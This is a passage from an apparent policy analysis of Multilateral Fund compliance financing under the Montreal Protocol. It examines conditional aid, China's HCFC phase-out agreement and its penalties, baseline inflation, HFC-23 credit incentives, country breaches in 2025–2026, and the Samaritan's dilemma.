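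Progress has still been considerable. The agreement's second review ended on 4 December 2026. The WTO's *Members finish review of Trade Facilitation Agreement, agree steps to boost implementation* (2026) puts the overall rate of implementation commitments at 89.6%, up from 71.6% at the end of 2021. The rate for the least-developed countries rose from 34.2% to 72.3%. Governments supply these figures themselves, so the figures are weak evidence of what happens at the border. They also can't show how fast the same countries would have moved under fixed deadlines, which some might never have accepted. But most countries have clearly made progress while deciding for themselves what they could not yet do.

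### Objections to making aid conditional

If most shortfalls come from incapacity, withholding aid looks perverse. Victor favours some conditions but also sets out several objections to them.

Conditionality is blunt, because when a fund stops paying, a government that has ignored its duties and a government whose only trained inspector has just resigned both lose the money. Victor thinks conditions are hard to apply to parties that are trying in good faith but have met unforeseen problems, since those parties may need patience and more money.

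Supporters of conditional aid reply that careful terms can make conditions much less blunt. In 1994 the Montreal parties made the Fund's money depend on one act, reporting baseline data. Countries had one to two years before they risked losing money, and those without real figures could send estimates. Victor suggested extending the condition to annual data, with two or three years' leeway. This is a good answer for reporting, because everyone can see whether a country has reported. Equally fair terms for converting a factory would be much harder to write.

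Conditions on aid also bind only the countries that need the money. In 1995 about half of all parties had not reported their annual data for 1993. Threatening to cut off aid would have put pressure on some of them, such as Mauritania, but several were industrialised countries, such as Italy, that drew nothing from the Fund.

For a long time, the loss of aid was the most credible penalty available, and it could only affect recipients. The usual reply is that rich countries face other pressures, such as trade measures and criticism at home, and that the parties should use those as well. That is right in principle, but the parties did not suspend any member's trade rights until the North Korean case in 2025, and Victor found that environmental groups paid little attention to the Implementation Committee's work.

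Conditions may also hurt the least capable countries most. Suppose a fund promises two countries $1 million each for a working import licence system by a certain date. One has an experienced ministry and might have a 90% chance of meeting the date, while the other has two overworked officials and might have a 40% chance. On average, the weaker country would receive $400,000 and the stronger one $900,000, although the weaker one needs the money more. If it misses the date, it has even less money to try again. Developing-country members of the Implementation Committee had a similar concern when the parties drew up the rule on baseline data, and they wanted terms that reflected how hard the figures were to collect.

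A fund can meet much of this objection by paying for the capacity first and attaching the condition to a step the money has made possible. The Multilateral Fund did roughly this with its grants for data collection. Mauritania, one of the few countries where the grants had not soon produced a baseline, responded almost at once when the parties threatened to cut off its funding. Supporters of conditions can fairly conclude that a threat sometimes reveals hidden capacity, and Victor argues that the Committee's "soft" methods work better with a "hard" edge behind them. But the case only shows that Mauritania could report its data. It might still have been unable to give up CFCs, and a threat would then only have taken away the money it needed.

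The most serious risk of limiting access to the Fund's money too readily is that countries leave the Protocol. The Fund is one of the main reasons that developing countries belong, and Victor warns that enough of them could end up making and using the chemicals outside the treaty to defeat its purpose. Countries that stayed might become less honest. In his view, strict conditions at the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble, had bred distrust and evasion.

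A country that leaves the treaty loses all its future aid and faces the trade restrictions on outsiders, so losing one payment is seldom a good reason to leave. As with holding out, this argument is less convincing for a large producer that could supply itself and its neighbours.

Defenders of conditions can also point to the bodies that adopt them. Chayes and Chayes note that the International Monetary Fund's board interpreted the fund's founding agreement to settle whether loans could depend on a country's economic performance. Under the Montreal Protocol, the Meeting of the Parties, where recipients have a voice, adopted the condition on baseline data. Recipients cannot easily claim that a condition they agreed to breaches the bargain, although a country that badly needs the money may agree to terms it would otherwise refuse.

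## The case for paying only against performance

Some people believe that most recipients need help but worry that some will exploit it. They usually propose that the fund pay in instalments, with each instalment depending on what the country has done so far.

The Multilateral Fund came to pay against performance. In its early years it mostly paid to convert one factory at a time, and a factory could convert as promised while its competitors expanded and the country's total consumption rose. Under the later multi-year agreements, a government promises to keep national consumption below a limit each year, and the Executive Committee promises a schedule of payments. If some factories expand, the government still has to keep the national total under the limit or risk losing the money.

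### China's agreement on HCFCs

The Multilateral Fund's *Updated Agreement Between the Government of China and the Executive Committee* covers the first stage of China's HCFC phase-out, from 2011 to 2015. It provides $270 million for the phase-out work and another $19.8 million in fees for the international agencies and donor governments that run the projects.

In return, China agreed to use no more than 18,865.4 tonnes in 2013 and 2014 and 16,978.9 tonnes in 2015, again weighted by ozone-depleting potential. The contract's limits were about 2% lower than the Protocol's in each year. They covered every user in the country, including factories that would never receive a grant, so China also had to set quotas for large users and restrict sales to industries with many small firms, such as foam-making.

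The Committee considered each year's payment at its last meeting of that year, when the latest complete consumption figures were for the previous year.

| Year | Payment ($ million) | Limit (tonnes) | Limits the Committee could check before paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 127.0 | None | None |
| 2012 | 32.9 | None | None |
| 2013 | 37.8 | 18,865.4 | None |
| 2014 | 32.4 | 18,865.4 | 2013 |
| 2015 | 39.9 | 16,978.9 | 2013 and 2014 |

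The Committee was due to pay out 73% of the money before it could check whether China had met any limit. Paying early makes sense because a factory has to buy new equipment before it can stop using HCFCs. The Multilateral Fund reported in 2010 that the Committee wanted countries to submit their 2013 figures before it approved a final tranche, so that payment could depend on meeting the 2013 freeze. But the 2015 limit, which required a 10% cut, came too late to affect any of the payments. China's main financial reason to make that cut was that it would want another agreement afterwards.

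To receive any tranche, China had to show that it had met every limit for which figures were due, and that an independent body had verified this. For later tranches, the government also had to confirm that it had an enforceable system of licences and quotas. Each industry had its own tranche, which also required a report on the past year, a plan for the next, "significant" progress on work already under way, and spending of more than 20% of the previous tranche. If foam makers fell behind, the air-conditioning industry could still get its money, but a breach of the national limit stopped payments to every industry. The spending condition was easy to meet, since China had to spend only about $7.3 million of the $36.4 million first tranche for room air conditioners to satisfy it for the second.

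To verify factory conversions, an independent body checked a random sample of at least 5% of the production lines converted that year, which also had to cover at least a tenth of the consumption that the industry had eliminated. If ten out of a hundred lines had not really converted, a random five would include at least one of them about 42% of the time. For national consumption, the verifier used official records of production, imports and exports. These records miss illegal production, as the later discovery of CFC-11 made illegally in China showed.

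The World Bank chose the verifier for national consumption, and the United Nations Development Programme, as lead agency, was responsible for choosing the one for factories. Both had to consult China first. They also ran projects under the agreement and earned fees on them, so neither was entirely disinterested. Many smaller countries faced much less checking. The Committee planned to verify each year only a fifth of those with a baseline of 360 tonnes or less (unweighted).

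China also agreed not to claim twice for the same tonnes. The agreement fixed a starting point of 18,865 tonnes and subtracted the 3,386 tonnes the Fund paid to eliminate under this agreement and the 59 it paid to eliminate under earlier projects. That left 15,420 tonnes for which China could still request funding. The national limit for 2015 was higher than this, presumably because the negotiators expected consumption to grow before the freeze. China could therefore lawfully use about 1,559 tonnes that the Fund would never pay it to eliminate, and the Fund would not pay to eliminate any growth beyond the limit either.

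Some clauses protected China. Later Committee decisions about other projects could not change the size of the grant, and the bar on further claims held only if the Committee met its own obligations. These terms partly address Kerr and colleagues' worry that donors will withhold the money once the recipient has done its part, although the Committee promised the money only "in principle". A clause that favoured donors may have been less wise. If China switched to a cheaper technology, the grant fell by the amount saved, so China had little reason to look for savings or report them.

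### What the penalty was worth

If China exceeded the national limit in any year, the Committee could reduce the grant by $160 for each weighted kilogram over the limit. That was twice the average price of a reduction, since the Fund was paying $270 million to eliminate 3,386 tonnes, or about $80 per kilogram. The table shows what China would have lost by exceeding the 2013 limit. However, only $72.3 million of the grant would still have been unpaid by the time the Committee saw the 2013 figures.

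| Excess over the 2013 limit | Tonnes over | Penalty ($ million) | Penalty as share of whole grant | Penalty as share of unpaid money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 189 | 30.2 | 11% | 42% |
| 2.4% | 453 | 72.4 | 27% | 100% |
| 5% | 943 | 150.9 | 56% | 209% |
| 10% | 1,887 | 301.8 | 112% | 417% |

An excess of about 9% would have cost China the equivalent of the whole grant, but the penalty for an excess of 2.4% already equalled everything the Committee had yet to pay. Any further excess cost China nothing unless the Committee could recover money it had already approved or deduct the rest from a later agreement. Front-loading the payments helped factories to convert, but it left the Committee with the least money to withhold just when the limits began to apply.

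The clause applies if China misses a limit "for any reason". Incapacity is therefore no defence under the contract, whereas Chayes and Chayes would treat it as one under a treaty. The Committee can still be lenient, since it "may" reduce the grant and must discuss each case. It can also restore payments on a new schedule once the country has caught up. After the Committee has ruled on a breach, that breach no longer blocks later tranches.

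The Committee's voting rules make it easier to withhold money than to impose a fine. A country that misses a limit automatically loses its entitlement to the next tranche, and gets the money only if the Committee agrees to release it. Donors can therefore hold up a payment by refusing consent. To impose a fine, they need the support of most recipient members, who may one day be fined under the same clause.

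Between November 2009 and July 2010, late funding seems to have been common and penalties rare. The Committee met three times in that period and imposed a penalty clause once. Countries and agencies had submitted only 87 of the 157 tranche requests due at those meetings, and the Committee wrote letters about the rest. That count may include some requests more than once, and many were probably late because of slow paperwork.

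### Rules that apply before any money flows

A contract governs what a country does after signing it, but governments and factory owners can also exploit a fund beforehand, by building plants that the fund will later pay to convert or by choosing a technology they expect to replace at the fund's expense.

Suppose a refrigerator production line costs an owner 10 to build if it uses HFCs and 11 if it uses a cleaner gas. Converting the HFC line later would cost 3. An owner who expects to pay for the conversion compares 13 with 11 and chooses the cleaner gas. If a fund will pay for it, the owner compares 10 with 11 and chooses HFCs. The owner saves 1, and the fund later spends 3 on the conversion. A cut-off date prevents this by making plants built after it ineligible for funding.

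For HCFCs, the Committee decided in April 2010 not to fund the conversion of any capacity installed after 21 September 2007, the last day of the meeting at which the parties adopted a faster phase-out. Owners who rushed to build after hearing the news therefore could not get conversion funding for that capacity. The date was also a concession, because the Fund's earlier rules had excluded factories built after 1995. The cut-off did not change the baseline, which the parties had set in 2007 as average consumption in 2009 and 2010, so a country could still raise its limits by running its existing factories harder in those two years.

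The parties were less strict about HFCs. In October 2016, when they adopted the Kigali Amendment, they set the cut-offs at 2020 and 2024. An owner who had read that decision could build an HFC line in 2018 and still qualify. Some delay was reasonable because many firms were still giving up HCFCs and often had no affordable alternative to HFCs, but the rule also covers firms that did have one.

The rules on paying twice to convert the same plant have moved in the same direction. When firms gave up CFCs in the 1990s, many switched to HCFCs with the Fund's help, and the Committee at first refused to pay them to give up HCFCs as well. Donors could argue that these firms had known HCFCs were a temporary solution, while the firms could answer that the Fund had approved the switch. As a compromise, the Committee agreed in 2010 to pay the full incremental cost of a second conversion only if the country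 needed it to meet its targets up to 2020, or if the conversion was among the cheapest ways to meet them. Otherwise it would pay only for installation, trials and training.

Most of those restrictions are gone for HFCs. Decision 95/86, the cost guidelines the Committee adopted in December 2024, treats a firm that replaced CFCs or HCFCs with HFCs as if it were converting for the first time. According to the Multilateral Fund's 2025 report, this applies even to firms that switched to the most climate-damaging HFCs after the Kigali Amendment, provided they did so under a plan the Committee had already approved, or with their own money before 2025. A firm that moves to a less climate-damaging HFC because nothing better is available can request more money if its country needs a further conversion to reach the final target.

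This is generous, but a strict rule would have encouraged firms to delay, as in the earlier example of waiting. Firms that had followed the HCFC schedule would have had to pay for the next conversion themselves, while firms that had delayed could have gone straight from HCFCs to a cleaner gas with the Fund's help.

A country's starting point limits the total funding it can claim, however many plants it has. For HCFCs, a country that applied early could use either its latest reported consumption or a forecast for 2009 and 2010 as its starting point. Countries had an incentive to exaggerate their forecasts, so the Committee adjusted them once the actual figures were available.

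The Committee has kept the starting point for HFCs, now measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, but has been slow to set it. The Multilateral Fund's *96th meeting of the Executive Committee concludes successfully* (2025) reports agreement on a method for estimating how much consumption is eligible. The Committee does not plan to consider the level until the end of 2029, although it is already approving plans for the first 10% cut. It will subtract the reductions it funds in the meantime from the starting point. But low-consuming countries that use HFCs only for repairs have no starting point, and some of the HFCs with a lower warming effect that firms adopt with the Fund's help remain eligible for funding even if the country has used up its eligible consumption.

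Decision 95/86 narrows some smaller loopholes and opens others. It lets small firms receive more per kilogram than the usual ceilings allow, so a firm just above the size limit would gain by reporting slightly less HFC use. For example, a maker of commercial refrigerators that uses 16 tonnes of HFCs can get up to $264,000, while one that uses 15 tonnes can get up to $326,700. To keep firms from presenting one production line as a small business, the Committee counts all of a firm's HFC use and excludes firms that belong wholly or partly to multinationals or make more than 40,000 units a year.

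None of these rules helps much if the limits are too high. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, examined the 84 HFC plans that the Committee had approved by June 2026 and found that 69 set limits for 2029 above the country's average use in 2020–22 (EIA, 2026). This is mostly because the baseline adds 65% of a country's old HCFC baseline to its HFC use in those years. For example, Bhutan used about 6,500 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, but its baseline is 13,105. Its proposed 2029 limit is 10% below that baseline but 82% above its actual use. Uganda, whose baseline contains little HCFC, would have to cut its actual use by 2%.

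The negotiators added the HCFC share because countries giving up HCFCs would temporarily need more HFCs, so some of the room under the limits is needed. The pandemic may also have lowered consumption in 2020–22. But EIA puts actual HCFC use in those years at 41% of the old baseline on average, well below the 65% in the formula. Under limits like Bhutan's, a country could meet a strict payment condition without doing anything. As a partial remedy, the Committee offers low-consuming countries 20% more funding if they commit to a 10% cut from their actual consumption.

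Saint Vincent and the Grenadines shows the danger of letting a country set its own timetable. It had proposed to return to compliance by 2035, but by June 2026 EIA was congratulating it on having already done so. A fund that had accepted 2035 as a milestone would have been paying for very little. The early return does not prove that the government had been stalling, because a small country's imports can vary a lot from year to year.

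### When to negotiate the conditions

Victor thinks the order of negotiation decides how strong such terms can be. In what he calls the "standard model", governments first agree on what a treaty requires and leave enforcement until later. By then, a government that expects to struggle has a strong reason to resist strict enforcement, and it can usually block it because big decisions need almost everyone's consent. When the Montreal parties designed their noncompliance procedure, some governments wanted to tie specific penalties and rewards to compliance, but others feared a strong procedure and refused. Victor concludes that governments should negotiate enforcement together with the obligations. Kerr finds that donors do better by signing before anyone knows the costs, which is another reason to start early.

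The history of the Fund's rules gives Victor's argument mixed support. In 2007 the parties negotiated duties and money together. They brought forward the phase-out of HCFCs in developing countries to 2030, apart from a small allowance for repairs, and in the same *Decision XIX/6* of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol promised "stable and sufficient" funding. On that understanding, they told the Committee to change the rules on post-1995 factories and second conversions. They negotiated both together again in 2016, when they included later cut-off dates for HFCs in the Kigali package. Donors wanted new obligations, and recipients could ask for easier terms in return.

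The issues the parties postponed did not go well either. They had asked for cost guidelines within two years of the Kigali Amendment, but the Committee took until December 2024, after the freeze on HFCs had begun for most developing countries. So negotiating everything at once gives both sides something to trade, and the side that wants the deal less tends to gain. Victor's own account of the 1992 climate convention supports this. Its negotiators worked on elaborate enforcement procedures from early on, then removed them because some governments feared being held to account.

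The usual objection to demanding strict terms at the outset is that countries may not join. By Victor's own account, the Fund was what brought most developing countries into the Protocol, and some might have stayed out if donors had also insisted on annual limits and penalties. Suppose that ten equal countries would join on lenient terms and deliver 70% of what they promise, while those that join on strict terms would deliver 95%. The strict treaty then achieves more only if at least eight countries join. If the countries that stay out are large producers that can sell to the others, even one or two may be too many.

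Trade restrictions on outsiders reduce this risk. Victor writes that, given both aid and the threat of sanctions, "no smart government would stay outside" the Protocol. But this describes a treaty that most major economies had already joined. The threat was weaker in 1990, when India and China were still holding out.

A fund can avoid some of this dilemma by putting the conditions in its grants. China had been a party for about twenty years when it accepted limits tighter than the treaty's, a penalty of $160 per kilogram, and a bar on repeat claims. It did so because $270 million was on offer and it would need more later. Victor's warning applies more to penalties in the treaty itself, where a country gains nothing by agreeing to them late. Donors can also add conditions when a party needs new money, as they did when they released aid to Russia in tranches. But such conditions work only while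 a country still wants something from the fund, and the smaller budget the parties agreed for 2027–2029 leaves the Committee with less to offer.

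## Whether funding changed how hard countries tried

The most obvious pattern in the data is that a country's use of the chemicals stays high until funding arrives and then falls. Both critics and defenders of compliance funds expect this pattern. Critics expect countries to wait because someone else will pay, while defenders expect them to wait because they cannot act without the money.

The two accounts imply different behavior before funding arrives. If aid weakens effort, capable governments would put off even cheap steps, such as licensing imports, and consumption would rise in the years that set the baseline. If aid makes effort possible, governments would take the cheap steps early and stall on the expensive ones, and shortfalls would be largest where the administration is weakest.

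Ideally, a researcher would compare similar countries with and without aid, but hardly any such pairs exist because nearly every developing country can draw on the Multilateral Fund. China and India joined the treaty only once there was a Fund, so nobody has seen how they would behave under the treaty without one. Countries also affect each other. Kelly (2004), in *The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol*, cites an official in Mongolia who expected no more CFC-12 from Russia, one of Mongolia's two suppliers, because Russia had stopped making it. Mongolia's imports would probably have fallen even without a grant.

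In December 2025, EIA (2025) found that 14 of the 122 countries with usable data were above their HFC baselines, and 8 of those 14 had an approved HFC plan. The Executive Committee had approved 73 such plans by then. If all 73 countries were among the 122, then 11% of countries with a plan were above their baselines, compared with 12% of those without one. This rough comparison shows little difference, but many of the plans were recent, and a country may lack a plan for the same reason that it lacks control over its imports.

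### China before and after sector funding

China is the best-documented case, because in the late 1990s the Fund changed how it paid China. Zhao and Ortolano, in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, combine national figures with interviews Zhao conducted between 1997 and 2001, mostly with officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou.

In 1993 China adopted a national programme with voluntary goals for 1996. Production of ozone-depleting substances exceeded its goal by 94% and consumption by 65%, although the Fund was already paying factories to convert.

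This project-by-project funding did not restrain factories that received no grant, and China's own rules did little to restrain them. The government had issued about 30 policies and regulations, but these were mostly vaguely worded circulars without penalties, and most exempted existing factories. Local environmental bureaus normally enforce China's pollution rules, but the national agency did not involve them until 1997, and some learned of a project only when invited to its opening. More than 1,000 small foam makers received no money, and many had never heard of the Fund or of any requirement to stop using CFCs.

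*The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol* (Zhao 2002) concludes that funding whole sectors worked far better because it closed major loopholes of this kind. Sector funding in China began with halons in 1998. As in the later HCFC agreement, each year's money depended on meeting a shared limit, in this case for the whole industry, so the government had a reason to control even the factories that received no grants. It issued production quotas, lowered them each year, and let firms trade them.

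It also made factories compete for the grants. Each halon producer that wanted to close a line named a price per kilogram, and the environment agency accepted the cheapest offers until the year's money ran out. If three factories asked for 5, 8 and 12 yuan and the agency could fund only two, the third would get nothing that year, so a factory that exaggerates its costs risks losing to a cheaper rival. This reduces but does not eliminate the problem in Kerr's model, where a fund overpays because only the recipient knows its costs. The first factory could have asked for 7 yuan and still won.

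By 1999 China's halon production and consumption were both about 44% below their 1995–97 average, and the country had met the 2002 freeze four years early. CFC consumption was 17% below the freeze level, and production was slightly below it. The halon and CFC closures finished on time, whereas projects under the old scheme had usually run late.

In the same years, the Fund also paid to train officials, the national project office gained experience, and the local bureaus started to inspect factories. The timing still slightly supports Zhao's explanation. The bureaus received orders in February 1997 to monitor the CFC phase-out, but CFC use did not begin to fall until 1999, whereas halon use fell in the first year of sector funding.

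The freeze was also an easier target than the goals China had missed. It was set at average consumption for 1995–97, so the 1996 overshoot raised it. If consumption in all three years had been as far above plan as in 1996, a level 17% below the average would still have been 37% above the original 1996 goal. This estimate is rough because the overshoot covers all controlled substances, while the 17% covers only CFCs.

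The Chinese case partly supports both sides of the dispute about effort. As the critics would expect, industrial ministries had a reason to overstate their consumption to qualify for more money. Yet Chinese officials also pushed to phase out the chemicals well ahead of the deadlines, because they thought acting early would cost less and feared that rich countries would lose interest and stop paying. In December 1994 the Fund was nearly $10 million short of what it needed for eligible projects. Expecting aid leads a government to delay only if it also expects the aid to be available later.

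The case of methyl bromide, a pesticide, fits the defenders' view better. China wanted help to test alternatives in its own soils before it accepted controls on the chemical, but it could get little of that help until it had accepted them. China had still not ratified the relevant amendment when Zhao and Ortolano wrote. Opposition from the agriculture ministry and the state tobacco monopoly also delayed ratification, so money alone might not have been enough to secure it.

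The Chinese record is good evidence that money tied to a national limit changed behaviour more than money tied to a single factory, and Zhao (2005) reaches the same conclusion about both government and industry. Because the record only compares these two kinds of funding, it cannot show what China would have done with no money.

### What evaluations of the Fund measured

Kelly's evaluation for the World Bank covers the whole Fund. By the end of 2002, the Fund had approved $1.48 billion in 134 countries. The approved projects were meant to eliminate about 173,000 tonnes of consumption, weighted by ozone-depleting potential, and had eliminated 127,890 by then.

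These totals count every tonne cut at a funded factory, even if the factory would have converted without the money. Some Chinese refrigerator makers, for instance, cut their use of CFCs to satisfy European buyers, and many others did so because they expected an environmental label to help their sales at home. China had fewer than 40 manufacturers, and 27 of them had the label by 1998. If one of them also received a grant, the Fund would have counted its entire reduction.

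Kelly's findings about the early years are more useful for judging effort. A country normally needed a national programme before it could receive money for investment. A World Bank review in 1993 found that governments often had little commitment to the policies in these programmes, and the Danish firm COWIconsult found in 1995 that this had led to significant and costly delays. Governments may have agreed to the programmes just to get the money. But outside agencies helped write the programmes, sometimes for ministries that had never run anything similar, so inexperience could also explain much of the weak commitment and delay.

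The World Bank unit that ran the projects also concluded that in many countries investment alone did little to reduce consumption. Without national rules, a firm could put old equipment back into use or build a new production line that used the same chemicals. In 2001 the Fund adopted a framework that tied money more closely to national compliance, much as it had already done for some sectors in China.

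The evaluators were not entirely independent. The World Bank earned fees from the Fund, although its evaluation department reported directly to the Bank's board. Some parties thought COWIconsult was too close to the agencies it was assessing. The Fund also had no formal monitoring and evaluation system until 1997, when much of the early money had already been spent.

The statistical work in these evaluations does not test whether funding changed how hard countries tried. COWIconsult tested whether projects run by the World Bank were more cost-effective than those run by two United Nations agencies, and found no significant difference. That result is weak evidence even about the agencies, because the Committee had set cost limits for all three. The test did not compare funded countries with unfunded ones, or the same countries before and after they could expect aid.

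### Whether countries inflated their baselines

For HFCs in most developing countries, the baseline years were 2020 to 2022. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), production and consumption in Article 5 countries began to fall in 2023, as would be expected if countries had inflated their baseline figures to win higher limits.

Ordinary business decisions could produce the same pattern. The treaty counts imports as consumption even if the gas sits in a warehouse, so importers who expected quotas had their own reasons to stock up beforehand. The pandemic had the opposite effect because it reduced demand in the baseline years.

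Figures for individual countries do not show a general spike in HFC consumption during the baseline years. EIA's briefings of December 2025 and June 2026 compare those years with 2024 for 19 countries seeking approval for HFC plans. With Belize's data corrected, consumption in 2024 was higher than the 2020–22 average in nine countries, lower in nine, and unchanged in Namibia. It fell by 18% in Brazil and 24% in Thailand, but rose by 25% in Nigeria and 152% in Botswana. Inflated baselines should have produced more falls than rises. Economic growth may have hidden some of the falls, however, and EIA found that several countries had reported unusually large increases during the baseline years.

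Botswana, Eritrea and Angola each reported 2024 consumption less than 0.04% below their limits. Botswana's average consumption in 2020–22 had been 60% below that limit. Importers may have bought all that their quotas allowed, which would mean that a generous limit encouraged growth. But the figures would look the same if officials had adjusted them to fit the limit.

For HCFCs, whose baseline years were 2009 and 2010, later consumption is only indirect evidence of whether countries inflated their baselines. In 2024 Article 5 countries used about 36% of their combined baseline, when the Protocol still allowed them 65%. Inflated baselines could explain this gap, but so could successful funded projects.

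Requests to change a baseline after the event are more revealing because the government must explain them. In November 2025 the parties dealt with requests from 11 countries, including Brazil and Nigeria. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026) describes several more. Armenia wanted its baseline raised by 56%, and the Committee rejected its evidence at four successive meetings. Armenia's representative admitted gaps in past controls and trouble tracking online purchases. An independent check of the baseline years is due in 2027.

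Belize asked for a 67% cut to its baseline because its officials had used the wrong conversion factors, and it supplied invoices and import licences to prove the error. Somalia asked for a higher baseline but promised to keep its existing target for 2029, so its limit for that year would not rise. Governments that were simply trying to inflate their limits would not have asked for a cut or made that promise.

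A lower baseline can still bring a country more money. After the parties approved Nigeria's revised baseline, the country had to make deeper cuts than it had planned, and it asked the Fund to pay for them. So whether a country revises its baseline up or down does not prove its motive. Invoices and customs records are better evidence, but countries with weak administrations are the least likely to have kept them. Those countries are also poorly equipped to manipulate their baselines, which takes some foresight and a working system for recording imports.

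### Carbon credits for destroying HFC-23

The clearest case of payment increasing the harm comes from outside the Multilateral Fund. Factories that make HCFC-22, a common refrigerant, also produce a small amount of HFC-23 as waste. A tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate about 14,800 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. Under the Clean Development Mechanism of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, factories in developing countries could earn credits for destroying the gas and sell them to buyers in rich countries.

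The Kyoto rules used an older figure of 11,700, so destroying one tonne of the waste gas earned 11,700 credits. A hypothetical factory that makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year might produce 150 tonnes of waste (1.5% of output) if it runs carefully, or 300 tonnes if it lets the share rise to 3%. At $10 a credit, destroying the extra 150 tonnes would earn about $17.6 million a year, far more than it costs to burn them. Wara (2007), in *Is the Global Carbon Market Working?*, estimated that buyers would pay about €4.7 billion for reductions that cost less than €100 million to make.

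The mechanism's designers anticipated this danger and let a factory earn credits only on HCFC-22 output up to its past level, and only for waste of up to 3% of that output. But a factory that could have kept its waste to 1.5% still gained by producing more. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse Incentives under the CDM*, examined the factories' monitoring reports and found that some produced more waste gas when they could claim credits than when they could not.

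The Russian evidence is stronger. Russian factories earned credits under a sister scheme, Joint Implementation, which left much of the oversight to the host government. *Perverse Effects of Carbon Markets on HFC-23 and SF6 Abatement Projects in Russia* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) covers every Russian project that destroyed HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride, another powerful greenhouse gas. All of them raised their waste gas to unprecedented levels once they could earn credits for the additional gas. Comparing each factory with its own past avoids most of the problems of comparing countries.

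A fund that pays incremental costs removes most of this incentive. If it pays a factory $1 million to destroy gas and the work costs $1 million, a factory that makes twice as much gas has twice the work and still no profit. The credits paid a market price unrelated to the cost, and did so every year, whereas the Multilateral Fund usually pays once to convert a production line and does not fund plants built after a cut-off date. The protection depends on how accurate the cost estimate is, however. A fund that paid a fixed sum per kilogram, well above the cost of the work, would recreate the problem on a smaller scale.

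The Protocol now requires countries to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable, which gives factories and governments a reason to underreport it. In 2024 Argentina, China, India and Mexico reported that their factories had generated 2,919 tonnes. China reported releasing 938 tonnes into the air, and the other three reported releasing none. EIA doubts this, because studies have found that some of the gas escapes even from the best-equipped factories.

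### The cases of 2025 and 2026

If aid weakened effort, one might expect shortfalls in countries that had secured funding or were confident it would come. If incapacity were the cause, the worst shortfalls should be in countries with no funding and little administrative capacity. The table lists the main HFC cases, in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

| Country | Year | Reported | Limit or baseline | Excess | Approved HFC plan by June 2026 |
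|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mali | 2024 | 1,773,126 | 399,935 | 343% | No |
| Cabo Verde | 2024 | 108,546 | 38,791 | 180% | No |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | 2024 | 45,975 | 25,280 | 82% | No |
| Albania | 2025 | 1,541,427 | 883,849 | 74% | Yes |
| Armenia | 2023 | 664,716 | 475,254 | 40% | Yes |
| Zambia | 2024 | 857,857 (later corrected) | 699,513 | 23% | No |
| Mongolia | 2025 | 67,925 | 57,309 | 19% | Yes |

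The three largest excesses are all in countries without an approved plan, which supports the defenders' view. But the funded cases are weaker evidence than they look. Mongolia submitted its plan only in December 2025, so the money could not have affected its imports that year. Armenia's figure comes from the year before its limit took effect, and as of July 2026 the country had not reported its 2024 consumption.

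Some of the excesses may not be real. In November 2025 the parties declared Zambia in breach. Its officials then found that they had counted refrigerant mixtures and their ingredients separately, and the corrected figures were within the limit. Five other countries cleared themselves of suspicion over their 2024 data in the same way. Such mistakes do suggest a lack of capacity, but only in record-keeping.

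Mali's claim of incapacity is plausible. Its government told the Committee that it could not afford a survey when it first reported its baseline, that its import licensing was not fully working in those years, and that conflict since 2012 had kept it from collecting invoices and customs papers. The United Nations Environment Programme, which helps the country, described it as very responsive. Mali has asked the parties to raise its baseline by 273.5%, but its only supporting evidence so far is signed declarations from importers.

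Even if the parties agreed to the new baseline of about 1.49 million tonnes, Mali's reported consumption for 2024 would still be 19% above it, so poor records from 2020–22 cannot explain the whole excess. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/13*, the parties had kept Mali eligible for aid to the degree that it supplied either a documented request or a plan of action. This condition requires information that an honest government should want to give, but Mali may not be able to produce the documents.

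Less is known about Cabo Verde. The Secretariat wrote to the government in April 2026 and again in June, but had received no reply by the Committee's July meeting. As with North Korea, the silence is weak evidence against incapacity, but a small ministry may have nobody who can explain the figures.

Countries that cannot draw on the Fund also miss their limits. Israel used 4.33 weighted tonnes of HCFCs in 2024, against a limit of 1.60, after a wartime order lifted import restrictions for defence and medical uses. Hope of a grant cannot explain that excess. Israel reported the breach itself and used 0.47 tonnes the next year. Its recovery shows how quickly a government with money and functioning controls can cut its use once its priorities change.

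North Korea comes closest to a natural experiment, because United Nations sanctions stopped its aid for reasons unrelated to the ozone layer. In December 2025, a month after the parties suspended its HCFC trade, the government replied that its plan had always depended on equipment and technology it never received. Yet its reported consumption had kept falling. It may have been able to do a good deal without aid, or sanctions may also have made the chemicals harder to buy. The figures are doubtful, though. In 2024 the country reported using about 30 tonnes more than it produced, which implies imports, but no other party had reported selling it any HCFCs after 2021.

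Saint Vincent and the Grenadines shows most clearly what a government can do before funding arrives. When the parties criticised its plan to return to compliance by 2035, it had already restricted imports for 2025 to about 68% below the previous year's consumption. That brought it back within its limit without an approved HFC plan, but it also left technicians short of gas to repair equipment in an economy that depends on tourism. In January 2026 the government raised the quota, and it now aims to be within its limit by 2027. It could evidently cut imports on its own authority, but it could not quickly replace the equipment that needed the gas.

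## Whether funders hold money back: Russia and the Global Environment Facility

A condition on aid changes what a government does only if the government believes the fund would stop paying. Critics who want strict conditions and defenders who fear them both tend to assume this threat is credible. Economists who study foreign aid are less sure, and Russia's breach of the Montreal Protocol in the 1990s was a hard test of whether it is.

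### The Samaritan's dilemma

In 1975 the American economist James Buchanan described what he called the Samaritan's dilemma. A donor who cares about someone in trouble wants to help whether or not that person has made an effort. The person knows this and makes less effort. Donors to a compliance fund have an extra reason to pay, because they also care about pollution. Suppose donors and a government value four outcomes as follows, on an invented scale.

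| | Fund pays | Fund withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Government makes an effort | Donors 6, government 3 | Donors 3, government 1 |
| Government makes no effort | Donors 2, government 4 | Donors 1, government 0 |

The donors do better by paying whether or not the government makes an effort. A government that sees this makes no effort and gets 4, and the donors get 2. If the donors could bind themselves to pay only for effort, the government would get 3 for making the effort and 0 for not making it, so it would make the effort and the donors would get 6. But once the government has failed to make the effort, withholding the money lowers the donors' result from 2 to 1, so the government has little reason to believe they would do it.

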